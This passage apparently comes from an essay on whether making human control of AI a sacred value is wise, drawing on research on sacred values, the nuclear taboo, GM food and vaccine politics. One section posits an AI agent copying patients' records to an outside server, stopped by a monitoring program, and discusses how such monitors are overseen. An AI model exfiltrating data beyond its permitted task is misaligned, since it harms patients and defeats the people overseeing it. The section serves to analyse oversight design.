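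The 14% figure also isn't an estimate for Iran as a whole, because the researchers recruited participants online, and 83% were men, about three-quarters had a university degree, and 44% lived abroad. The researchers' earlier study, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), *Emerging sacred values*, also found signs of a sacred value, but it included only 72 young Iranians, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010). Atran, Medin and Ginges worked on both the 2010 study and the one about settlers and Palestinians, so the Iranian result isn't an independent replication.

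Even taken at face value, the study gives advocates limited encouragement. Iran's leaders had defended the programme for years in religious and nationalist language, and the value was most common among people who seemed close to the government. A campaign for human control would have no state broadcaster and might take longer to reach one person in seven. The Iranians were also defending their right to have a technology, whereas advocates of human control want to limit how one is used. A government that wanted to lead the world in AI could use the same rhetoric against human control, by calling every safeguard a foreign attempt to hold the country back.

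### The long record of nuclear non-use

By 2018, no army had used nuclear weapons for 73 years, although many people had expected their use to continue after the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. In *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2018) notes this record and attributes it partly to a taboo. In an earlier article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she argues that using nuclear weapons has become "practically unthinkable" and names a worldwide grassroots movement among the causes. If she is right, campaigners helped create a prohibition that has restrained the world's most powerful governments.

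If h, the annual failure rate, were 4%, a rule would last 73 years only about one time in twenty, so the record makes a much higher rate hard to believe. At 1%, a rule would last that long about half the time, and at 0.1%, more than nine times in ten. We can't tell from the record which of these rates is closest to the truth. We also can't separate the effect of the taboo from that of the fear of retaliation, which would have restrained even a leader with no moral objection.

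Survey experiments test whether the public holds a true taboo by asking people about cases where a nuclear strike would be useful. If it does, changing the costs and benefits shouldn't easily change its view of whether a strike is wrong, as Washington Monthly (2011) explained. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their support depended largely on how useful the weapons would be militarily.

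Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in a modern setting. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could either send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon (Stanford News, 2017). About 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Almost 60% still approved when the strike would kill two million civilians, Sagan said at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

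These respondents faced a tragic trade-off between a prohibition and the lives of their own soldiers, so their answers don't show that they would have allowed a nuclear strike to save money. This shouldn't reassure advocates of human control, because suppliers will also offer hospitals and armies a way to save lives. The results of *Atomic Aversion* are harder to explain as a tragic trade-off, because military usefulness was enough to sway people, and it is closer to an ordinary good, even if soldiers' lives sometimes depend on it.

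Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that experiments like these rely on fictitious scenarios with no real political stakes. In an actual crisis, opposition politicians and allied governments would argue against a strike, and respondents might change their minds. The scenarios can also leave out the danger of retaliation. Lawfare describes similar experiments in the United States and India in which 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

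Leaving out retaliation makes the experiments less realistic but a better test of the taboo, because respondents who don't have to fear a nuclear response have fewer other reasons to refuse a nuclear strike. A large share of respondents did not refuse.

### What would restrain a leader

Sagan concludes that the public is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons in a war. This is evidence against the idea that leaders avoid taboo trade-offs because they expect punishment. At least in the scenario with Iran, most voters would have approved if the president had told them that he had saved 20,000 soldiers.

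The experiments don't show what the president would do. He might feel a horror that respondents don't, since he would be giving a real order and living with the result. His generals might also object. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, an article in The Journal of Strategic Studies, accepts that aversion to nuclear weapons has affected leaders' decisions but treats the taboo's strength as an open question. A president may also hold back because he wrongly believes that the public would be outraged. That belief could protect the rule for decades, but a president who was briefed on the polls might abandon it.

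A little direct evidence about leaders and sacred values comes from early 2007, when Atran, Axelrod and a colleague put possible deals to leaders of Hamas, Fatah and Israel. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the researchers added American aid to the deal, he said, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." An apology would matter to him, but "only as a beginning", since something also had to be done about the houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, was willing to consider a Palestinian state if the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He too had further demands, including new textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of missile range.

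Atran and Axelrod found that leaders mostly responded as their publics did, but treated a symbolic concession as the start of negotiations over material things. These were only a few interviews, and politicians have reasons to sound unbending. Still, the interviews suggest that a leader can sincerely refuse an insulting offer and then bargain hard once the other side has shown respect.

A hospital's director could behave in the same way. If she shares the doctor's view, she will turn the supplier away even when nobody is watching, but if she only fears the doctor's anger, she may wait until the doctor retires. A campaign that relies on outrage should therefore try to persuade the directors too, because they will still be making decisions after public attention has moved on.

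### Nobody has a number for AI

Nobody appears to have measured h for any AI norm, so the rates of 1%, 5% and 10% are illustrations. An advocate who claims that making a rule sacred would lower its rate from 5% to 1% is guessing at both figures.

We can't use the nuclear record to estimate how much longer a sacred rule about human control over AI would last than an ordinary one. A president rarely has occasion to use a nuclear weapon, and the whole world would know if he did. A hospital has to choose between patients every week, and a manager could hand those decisions to AI one ward at a time without attracting much notice. Washington Monthly quotes Tannenwald as saying that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons is that people think of them as different from conventional ones. Doctors already use software for many things, so it will be harder to keep people thinking of one use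 as different in kind.

Researchers could fairly cheaply measure how often an ordinary AI rule fails. They would list hospitals that require a doctor's approval for intensive-care beds, then check every year which had dropped the requirement or stopped giving doctors time to disagree. Among 100 such hospitals, a 1% annual rate would produce about one failure a year and a 5% rate about five, so a few years would be enough to tell the two rates apart.

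It would be harder to learn how much sacralization lowers the rate. Staff may find it easiest to treat a rule as sacred where nobody has had much reason to break it, and such a rule would have lasted anyway. The researchers would need to compare hospitals that faced similar offers and staff shortages, and record how doctors felt about the rule before the offers arrived.

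## When a sacred rule blocks automation that would help

If the hospital's managers won't look at a supplier's figures, the supplier can't wear them down by improving his offer, but they also won't find out when he is right. Suppose his system would save ten patients a year whom the doctors would lose. Over the next 20 years, a rule with a 5% annual failure rate would keep the system out for about 13 years on average, and a sacred rule with a 1% rate for about 18. More than 50 additional patients would die because the sacred rule lasted longer. The doctor would never learn this, because she would have to do a calculation she finds offensive.

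### Why the numbers stop mattering

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that people refuse such calculations because protected values, roughly what Tetlock calls sacred values, express absolute rules about actions, not about consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to wipe out a species has a rule against doing it, which is different from wanting as many species as possible to survive.

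If they are right, people with protected values should show quantity insensitivity, which means caring little about how much good or harm an action does. They should also show omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting.

Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested this with scenarios such as a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save all 20 but wipe out two others downstream. Participants gave the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept to save the 20, and their score was that number divided by 20. Someone who only wanted to minimize extinctions would accept 19 and score 0.95. Someone who refused to cause any would score 0, even though the 20 threatened species would then die out. Scores tended to be lower among participants who said that causing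 extinctions was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits.

A doctor with the same attitude could let patients die rather than cause a smaller number of deaths. Suppose that in a year the triage software would save 30 patients whom the staff would lose, but lose five whom the staff would save. She may see the 30 deaths as bad luck and the five as the hospital's fault for installing the software.

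Not every study has found an omission bias. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values tended to prefer acting, and more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. A doctor who felt obliged to save every patient she could might demand the software. So it matters whether a campaign teaches people "never let a machine decide" or "always protect the patient".

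### Asking the question differently

People may also start to care about the numbers again if the question is put differently. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students three stories, about the dam, a famine and a forest. Half the students named their own limit, as in the earlier experiments. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether they would open the dam if doing so killed two species downstream, then six, ten, fourteen and eighteen.

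Among students who named their own limit, those with protected values again accepted less harm for the greater good than other students did, but among students who answered the series, those with protected values accepted more. The number of relevant protected values a student held correlated with willingness to accept harm at −0.57 in the first group and +0.38 in the second. In both groups the difference was reliable for the dam and the forest but not for the famine.

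Bartels and Medin think the first format draws attention to the line between no harm and some harm, while the second draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to an heirloom, which its owner may not want to sell at any price, but if she does sell, her respect for it is a reason to get the best price.

This was a small experiment, and different students answered each format, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The series of questions may also have suggested to students that they should make a trade. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that people with sacred values can't take consequences into account. The doctor might care more than anyone about the 30 patients if she saw a table of likely deaths under each system.

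But in a hospital where human control is sacred, a manager may never draw up that table for fear of being blamed for hesitating, as Robert was. The doctor then won't see the question in the form that might have changed her mind.

### Opposition to genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is the best-studied case of people rejecting a technology regardless of its benefits. In the summer of 2013, Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population on age, gender and income. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71%, or 46% of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

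Later research found the same attitude in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries. The figures for everyone surveyed come from slides for an earlier talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), which seem to describe the same survey.

| Country | Share of opponents who would ban it whatever the risks and benefits | Share of everyone surveyed |
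|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.3% | 53% |
| Germany | 87.4% | 73% |
| France | 93.1% | 85% |

These opponents were also more likely than others to say that the amount doesn't matter, which is quantity insensitivity. They were less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it.

Supporters of a technology can be absolutist too. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) asked opponents of GM crops in Germany whether they agreed with three absolutist statements. Supporters were given reversed versions, such as that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Opponents agreed with 2.29 of the three statements on average, and supporters with 1.42. An advocate of human control may therefore face people who want automation whatever it does to patients, though supporters in this survey were less absolutist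 than opponents.

In a pilot study, Scott et al. tested whether arguments for GM food weaken absolute opposition to it. Some of the 355 online workers first read ten arguments, including that GM food could prevent blindness among the world's poor. Absolute opposition was 29% among those workers and 35% among those who hadn't yet read the arguments. This difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

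Moral arguments may work better. In the experiment on the 2019 slides, 31% of absolute opponents changed their minds after a moral counterargument, compared with 18% or fewer after arguments about safety, naturalness or playing God. So a hospital that wants its staff to accept good software might do better to talk about what it owes patients than to send another safety report, though a supplier could use the same technique to sell bad software.

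### Golden Rice and the courts

Opponents of GM food have also resisted Golden Rice, a crop meant to save children's sight. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The rice could prevent only some of these cases, so the total overstates the harm from delaying it.

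The Philippines was the first country to approve the rice, and its regulators permitted commercial growing in July 2021. Opponents led by the farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace went to the Supreme Court in October 2022. In April 2023, the court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy for environmental harm, the Inquirer reported. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024. According to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), one of the rice's developers, the appeals court modified its decision that August, and the institute asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

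The court cited conflicting scientific views, although the case looks like a sacred value blocking a useful technology. It said the rice could not be grown until government agencies submitted proof of safety and met all legal requirements. Evidence could satisfy those conditions, at least in principle. The scientists involved say the rice is safe, and regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have assessed it favourably.

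The opponents also object on practical grounds that farmers should keep control of their seeds. Moral opposition cannot explain the whole delay. Activists did attack at least one test field, but researchers also spent two decades developing the rice.

The Philippines hasn't rejected GM rice altogether either. By June 2026 it had approved another variety, rich in iron and zinc, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend that one too, for health, environmental and economic reasons.

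We can't tell from such reasons how many opponents would accept a GM crop that met all their demands. Some may hold an absolute view and argue about safety because judges will listen to that, so we can't use the case to measure how much harm moral absolutism does. But the case suggests how a small group could get a court to block a technology without persuading anyone to share its moral view. Campaigners who thought triage software indecent could ask a court to stop it because it hadn't been proven safe. The judge might agree without sharing their view or considering the patients who would die while the software was blocked.

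### Excusing the harm a good cause does

People may also be slow to correct a moralized policy because they forgive the harm it does. In *Moralization of Covid-19 health response*, Graso, Chen and Reynolds (2021) asked Americans to judge costs such as deaths, illness, public shaming and police abuse of power. Participants found the same costs more acceptable when they came from efforts to protect people from Covid-19 than when they came from efforts to protect the economy or reduce traffic deaths.

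Some of this may be reasonable, because people can accept more harm from a policy they expect to do more good. The responses in the second experiment are harder to excuse. New Zealanders gave a lower quality rating to a research proposal that questioned the country's policy of eliminating the virus than to one that questioned abandoning that policy, although both proposals contained the same amount of information about methods.

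A hospital that treats human control as sacred might call a death a sad necessity if the patient died waiting for a doctor to decide, but a scandal if software decided in a second and got it wrong. It might also find fault with any trial that favoured the software, while accepting one that favoured the doctors.

### Taking the controls from a pilot

A fighter pilot who turns too hard can lose consciousness because blood drains from his brain. At high speed and low altitude, he may have only seconds before he hits the ground. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. Its computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. The system has saved several pilots.

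An automated system that takes control of a plane to save its pilot breaks a rule of human approval, because nobody approves the takeover first. Asking for permission would defeat the purpose, since the only person on board may be unconscious. If advocates made "no machine may take control without a person's consent" sacred and applied it literally, pilots would die.

The system largely preserves people's ability to correct it. A conscious pilot can override it, and an unconscious pilot regains control when he wakes up. For a few seconds nobody on board can correct the system, but without it the unconscious pilot would soon die and never regain control.

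It is also compatible with self-government, because officials who answer to an elected government chose the system in advance and can change or remove it. It would not be compatible if only the manufacturer could alter the software and the air force had forgotten how to fly without it.

Most supporters of human control would probably make an exception for the pilot. But the triage supplier could also use an exception for saving lives to justify its software. An advocate can defend the pilot's exception without conceding that software may decide whenever it saves lives. She can argue that the collision system protects the person whose controls it takes and doesn't choose between people, whereas the triage software gives one patient the bed and leaves another without it.

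Self-driving cars are a harder case because they may prevent many ordinary crashes but might occasionally have to choose whom to hit. Jauernig and colleagues cite the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who argues that we should regard such cars with moral scepticism because machines shouldn't make such decisions, whatever the gain in safety. Traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year. If self-driving cars could prevent even 1% of those deaths, banning them everywhere because of the rare dilemmas would result in over 10,000 preventable deaths a year.

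### Safety systems that act before anyone can approve

Requiring human approval can also make AI harder to control. Imagine an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, managing a hospital's records. It begins copying patients' files to an outside server at 1,000 a second. A second program detects this and could cut the connection within a hundredth of a second, after about ten files. If it has to wait for a technician who needs 30 seconds to read the alert and approve, the agent will have copied 30,000 files.

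A rule that no machine may act without human approval would forbid the faster response. An advocate might try to fix this by letting machines stop things without permission but not start them. That works when a machine cuts a connection to stop files from being copied, because somebody can restore the connection later. But a program that stopped a ventilator could kill the patient. The rule would need a list of which stops people can easily undo, and engineers would have to revise that list as the equipment changed, which would be very hard if every revision looked like a betrayal.

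Automatic monitoring brings its own danger, because people also have to control the program that watches the AI systems. They need to be able to inspect its decisions afterwards, test it and switch it off. Requiring a human signature on each decision would add little control at the speed the program works.

### If some AI systems turned out to matter

Human control includes the power to change, stop or replace a system, and today few people think using this power wrongs the system. That could change if researchers found good evidence that some AI systems can suffer. People might then want to limit experiments that cause suffering, or require a good reason before anyone deletes such a system.

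People could change an ordinary rule to keep the power to pause a dangerous system while giving up the power to torment it for fun. Under a sacred rule, anyone who proposed this might look like a traitor to humanity for asking people to give up some authority over machines for the machines' sake. Those who held the value most firmly would also have the least reason to look at the evidence, because no finding could change their view of who should have the power.

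The opposite mistake is also possible. The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović thinks people too readily see minds where there are none. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026), he explains this as a habit that evolution favoured, because mistaking a shadow for an enemy was less dangerous for our ancestors than the reverse. He maintains that current AI systems have no intentions, emotions or desires, and he counts belief in their sentience as an instance of this bias.

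If he is right, people who care about AI welfare could weaken human control for nothing, and a sacred rule would protect against that. But even if he is right about current systems, nobody knows what AI systems will be like decades from now, when advocates hope their rule will still be in force. It would be safer to demand strong evidence before limiting human control than to adopt a rule that no evidence could change.

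### Turning too much into a moral problem

Bracanović mainly criticizes the field of AI ethics. He argues that its ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, worry more than the risks warrant, and sometimes find a moral problem where there is none or where people already know the right answer. He attributes this partly to evolution and partly to ethicists' professional need for new problems to publish about.

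In 1991, the philosopher James Rachels wrote about a couple who had conceived a child to obtain bone marrow for their dying daughter. Several ethicists had condemned the parents for using the new baby merely as a means. The practice has since become fairly uncontroversial. If that first reaction had become a sacred rule, other families might have lost children because of the ethicists' hasty judgement.

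The evidence about AI is much weaker, as Bracanović admits. He found 938 publications on the ethics of self-driving cars since 2010, or about 59 a year, compared with about 25 a year on the ethics of cloning since 1997. But self-driving cars could affect far more people than cloning has, so they may deserve more attention. Counting publications also can't show that any particular worry is exaggerated.

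His argument is still useful to an advocate deciding when to sacralize a rule. Campaigns find it easiest to stir up moral feeling about a technology while it is new and frightening, which is also when people know least about it. If campaigns make a rule sacred then, it may preserve their early mistakes along with their good judgement.

### When it pays to tie your hands

A defender of the sacred rule can accept most of this and reply that the rule is meant to be inflexible. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. The hospital's managers may need the same protection from a persuasive supplier. Tanner and Medin's results offer some support, since people with strong protected values made the same choices however the researchers framed them, while people with few such values were easily swayed by the framing.

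Whether the reply succeeds depends on how well people would judge exceptions if the rule allowed them. Suppose the hospital will receive ten proposals for automation, of which three would each save ten lives and seven would each cause ten deaths. A careful board accepts 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, so on average it saves 24 lives and loses 14, which is better than refusing every proposal. If the managers are short of money and the supplier's salesmen are persuasive, the board might accept half of the bad proposals instead. It would then still save 24 lives on average but lose 35, and the hospital would have been better off with a rule that allowed no exceptions.

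So the case for binding people to a rule in advance is strongest when they will be under pressure, bad exceptions look much like good ones, and they couldn't reverse a bad exception once they made it. Handing an army's decisions to kill over to software might meet all three conditions. The collision system meets none of them very well, because engineers can test it repeatedly against simulated mountains, and the air force can switch it off if it performs badly.

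Ulysses also differed from someone with a sacred value. He thought about the danger beforehand and decided how long he should stay tied up, and the sailors released him once the ship had passed the Sirens. People who hold a value sacred may never have weighed it against anything, and they have no agreed time for setting it aside. The collision system is closer to what Ulysses did, because the air force decided with a clear head that a machine should take the controls when the pilot could no longer be trusted with them.

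### Refusals that nobody examined

An advocate can't easily tell from outside whether a rule is blocking bad proposals or good ones. A hospital that turns down twelve systems in a row may have been right every time. The advocate can learn more by asking whether anyone who refused them had read the trials or could say roughly how many patients each system might have saved. If nobody could give an estimate, the hospital was right only by luck, if it was right at all.

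Confidence is a poor substitute for this check. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) found that people in a representative American sample who were more extremely opposed to GM food knew less about science and genetics but thought they understood GM food better. The study doesn't show that strong opposition makes people ignorant, since ignorance could also make them opposed. But a board whose members are sure they understand triage software may be the one that most needs somebody to read the trials.

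The hospital could keep a record of every system it refuses, with the expected benefit, the evidence and the name of whoever checked it. Staff who hold human control sacred will object to estimating the benefit, so the managers could give that job to a statistician from another hospital, who would report each year how many lives the refused systems might have saved and how many deaths they might have caused.

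## When human control becomes the badge of one party

Partisan capture happens when a value comes to mark membership of one political party, so the other side rejects it. The statistician's report will help only if people on both sides believe it, but if human control has become one party's cause, many voters will judge her figures by who hired her. Partisan capture also threatens durability, the main benefit of making a rule sacred, because a rule that half the country wants to repeal may not last long, however fiercely the other half defends it.

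### How a value loses half its public

Suppose a state legislator proposes a law requiring a doctor, rather than software, to decide who gets each intensive-care bed. She is a Democrat, and so are the first colleagues to join her, perhaps only because she asked her friends first. They call the bill a matter of human dignity. A Republican leader who dislikes the sponsor, or wants to please hospital managers, opposes it. Most voters have never thought about triage software and won't read the trials, so they follow what people like them seem to think, which is sensible for someone busy with a job and children. A Republican nurse who would have agreed with the doctor a year earlier now thinks of "not for sale" as a Democratic slogan.

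Sacred language makes this partisan divide harder to undo. Legislators who disagree about an ordinary rule can compromise by exempting small hospitals or giving everyone three more years to comply. If a bill's supporters find any such compromise offensive, its opponents can only win or lose, which gives them a strong reason to tell their voters that human control over AI is an attack on them.

Overall poll results can hide a partisan split. If two parties are equal in size and 80% of each supports human control, support can rise to 95% in one and fall to 45% in the other while the total drops only to 70%.

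The rule would be in much more danger than that figure implies. The earlier illustration used failure rates of 1% a year for a sacred rule and 5% for an ordinary one. If the hostile party takes power twice in 20 years, and each time has an even chance of repealing the sacred rule in its first year, the rule's chance of lasting all 20 years drops from 82% to about 21%. An ordinary rule that neither party cares much about would have a better chance, at 36%.

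### The vaccine that arrived with a political fight

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes nearly all cervical cancer. In 2006 American regulators approved a vaccine against it for girls and young women. Its maker, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine for school attendance, and in February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered such a requirement. The Texas legislature blocked his order within months, and few states ever adopted a requirement.

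The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), blames the way Americans first heard about the HPV vaccine. He compares it with the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, most states came to require it, and hardly anyone treated it as a political question. Parents usually learned about that vaccine from their child's doctor, whereas they learned about the HPV vaccine from news reports in which politicians and activists were already fighting over it.

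Kahan and four colleagues had tested part of this explanation in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. They classified participants by cultural outlook, such as whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and gave most of them arguments for and against compulsory vaccination. Reading the arguments increased disagreement between people with different outlooks. In some versions, the arguments came from invented experts whose photographs and book titles hinted at their outlooks. The division grew when each expert took the side readers would expect, and shrank when the experts swapped sides.

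The comparison between the two vaccines is less conclusive than the experiment. Doctors gave one to babies and the other to girls of 11 or 12, and parents are more likely to think about sex in the second case, whoever is lobbying. Perry was also a Republican, so the fight didn't begin as a simple one between Republicans and Democrats. Still, the case should worry an advocate who plans to launch a campaign for human control with whichever politicians respond first, because the others may have learned what "human control" means from her opponents by the time she approaches them.

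### Agreement on control, disagreement on speed

So far, Americans of both parties seem to want human control. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The September AP-NORC poll also found that most people in both parties favour keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

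Other questions about AI divide the parties more. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found almost no gap in general concern, but its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found a large one over whether the United States should lead in AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a gap over how serious the risks are, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found one over whether the government has done enough.

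| Date | Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| February 2026 | Morning Consult | A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | 81% | 81% |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | 34% | 54% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
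| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control is highly important | Majority | Majority |

The pollsters used different wordings, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Democrats and Republicans still share the value of human control, while they are drifting apart on how fast AI should advance and how dangerous it is. These views are compatible, since a Republican who wants to beat China to the best AI systems can also want an officer to decide whom those systems kill.

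The agreement may be shallow. Few Republican voters have had to choose between human control and something their party wants badly, such as a lead over China. If a popular president told them that human approval was slowing the army down, some of the 81% would presumably reconsider.

The parties have not moved apart on everything. Between the Annenberg centre's surveys in February–March and June–July 2026, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap shrank by two points, which could be due to chance. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from a September survey that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". YouGov conducted that survey in the same week as its other survey, which found the 24-point gap on very serious risks. Perhaps the parties differ mainly in how alarmed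 they are, and agree more on milder questions about what to do.

Politicians from both parties have also acted together. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill after 17 Republican governors, among others, objected. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes these events and reports the team's own survey from April 2025, in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for ideology, age, income and similar characteristics.

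### The worried party used to be the other one

An advocate looking for natural supporters in the 2026 figures might choose Democrats, but a few years earlier she would have chosen Republicans. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI concerned them more than it excited them. The Republican share then fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, while the Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 51%.

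Psychology seemed to explain the earlier pattern. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed Americans online and found that more socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars, and thought it riskier. Ideology made no difference for trivial tasks such as recommending music. They linked the aversion to earlier findings that conservatives are more sensitive to threats.

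If a stable trait like that decided people's views on AI, Republicans should still be the more worried party. But in the first study, ideology by itself explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in people's comfort with AI, so a change of government could easily outweigh it. The Washington Times (2026) connects the newer pattern with an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. In June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, 52% of Republicans but only 30% of Democrats thought the government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*. The parties might swap again under a Democratic president who championed AI, and a campaign that had tied itself to the more worried party of 2026 would then be tied to the less worried one.

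Castelo and Ward also tried to change conservatives' minds by arguing in conservative terms. They had 400 Americans read one of two short cases for AI in healthcare. One said AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity that had worked for health insurance in earlier research. The other said AI would give people fairer access to care. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and liberals liked AI less after reading about purity than after reading about fairness. They then recruited 200 conservatives and added tradition and patriotism to the conservative version. It still did no better, with average support of 6.23 against 6.26 for the version about fairness and care.

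Those texts argued for AI, so they don't directly test a campaign for human control. Such a campaign would also be easier, because most Republicans already agree with it. But an advocate shouldn't assume she can start with progressive language and win over conservatives later by adding patriotic language. In the first of the two experiments, the adapted message did not do measurably better among conservatives and did worse among liberals, though the comparison included only about 50 conservatives.

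### When the other side looks dangerous

People can also start to moralize their own position because of how their opponents behave. Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, is the blackfaced helper of Saint Nicholas in a Dutch children's festival, and the Dutch have argued over him for years. *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* (D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg, 2021) reports three experiments with 823 people who wanted to keep the traditional figure. They all read an invented news item about activists who planned to change him. In one version, the activists wanted a debate based on "understanding, tolerance, and solidarity", and in another they planned intimidation, provocation and, if necessary, violence.

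Before and after reading, participants rated how far their view of Zwarte Piet reflected their core moral beliefs. After the researchers adjusted for initial ratings, those who read about the threatening activists scored 0.17 to 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read about the peaceful ones. Anger, contempt and disgust seemed to account for the difference. Moral conviction fell slightly in all three experiments among those who read about the peaceful activists.

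These effects were small, and the researchers measured them minutes after participants finished reading. They studied only one side of one debate and gave no one a neutral text for comparison. Participants who saw Dutch society as more polarized had stronger moral convictions on the subject, but the threatening article didn't affect them more than it affected other participants.

The experiments suggest how one party's capture of human control could give its opponents a sacred value of their own. Suppose the doctor's allies picket the hospital and call its managers killers. A manager who merely wanted cheaper software may come to feel that he is defending progress, or his staff, against dangerous people. He would then refuse compromises he would have accepted before. A separate danger is that people of any party may resent the moral pressure itself.

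### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute over human control gave American politicians an opportunity to split in 2026. Early that year Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth barred the company from his department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

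Anthropic challenged both decisions in court and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the department had used the first law for "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

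On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers the risk that "any person" will, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). So the government didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but in mid-November the exclusion was still in force, and contractors who relied on Claude for federal work faced legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

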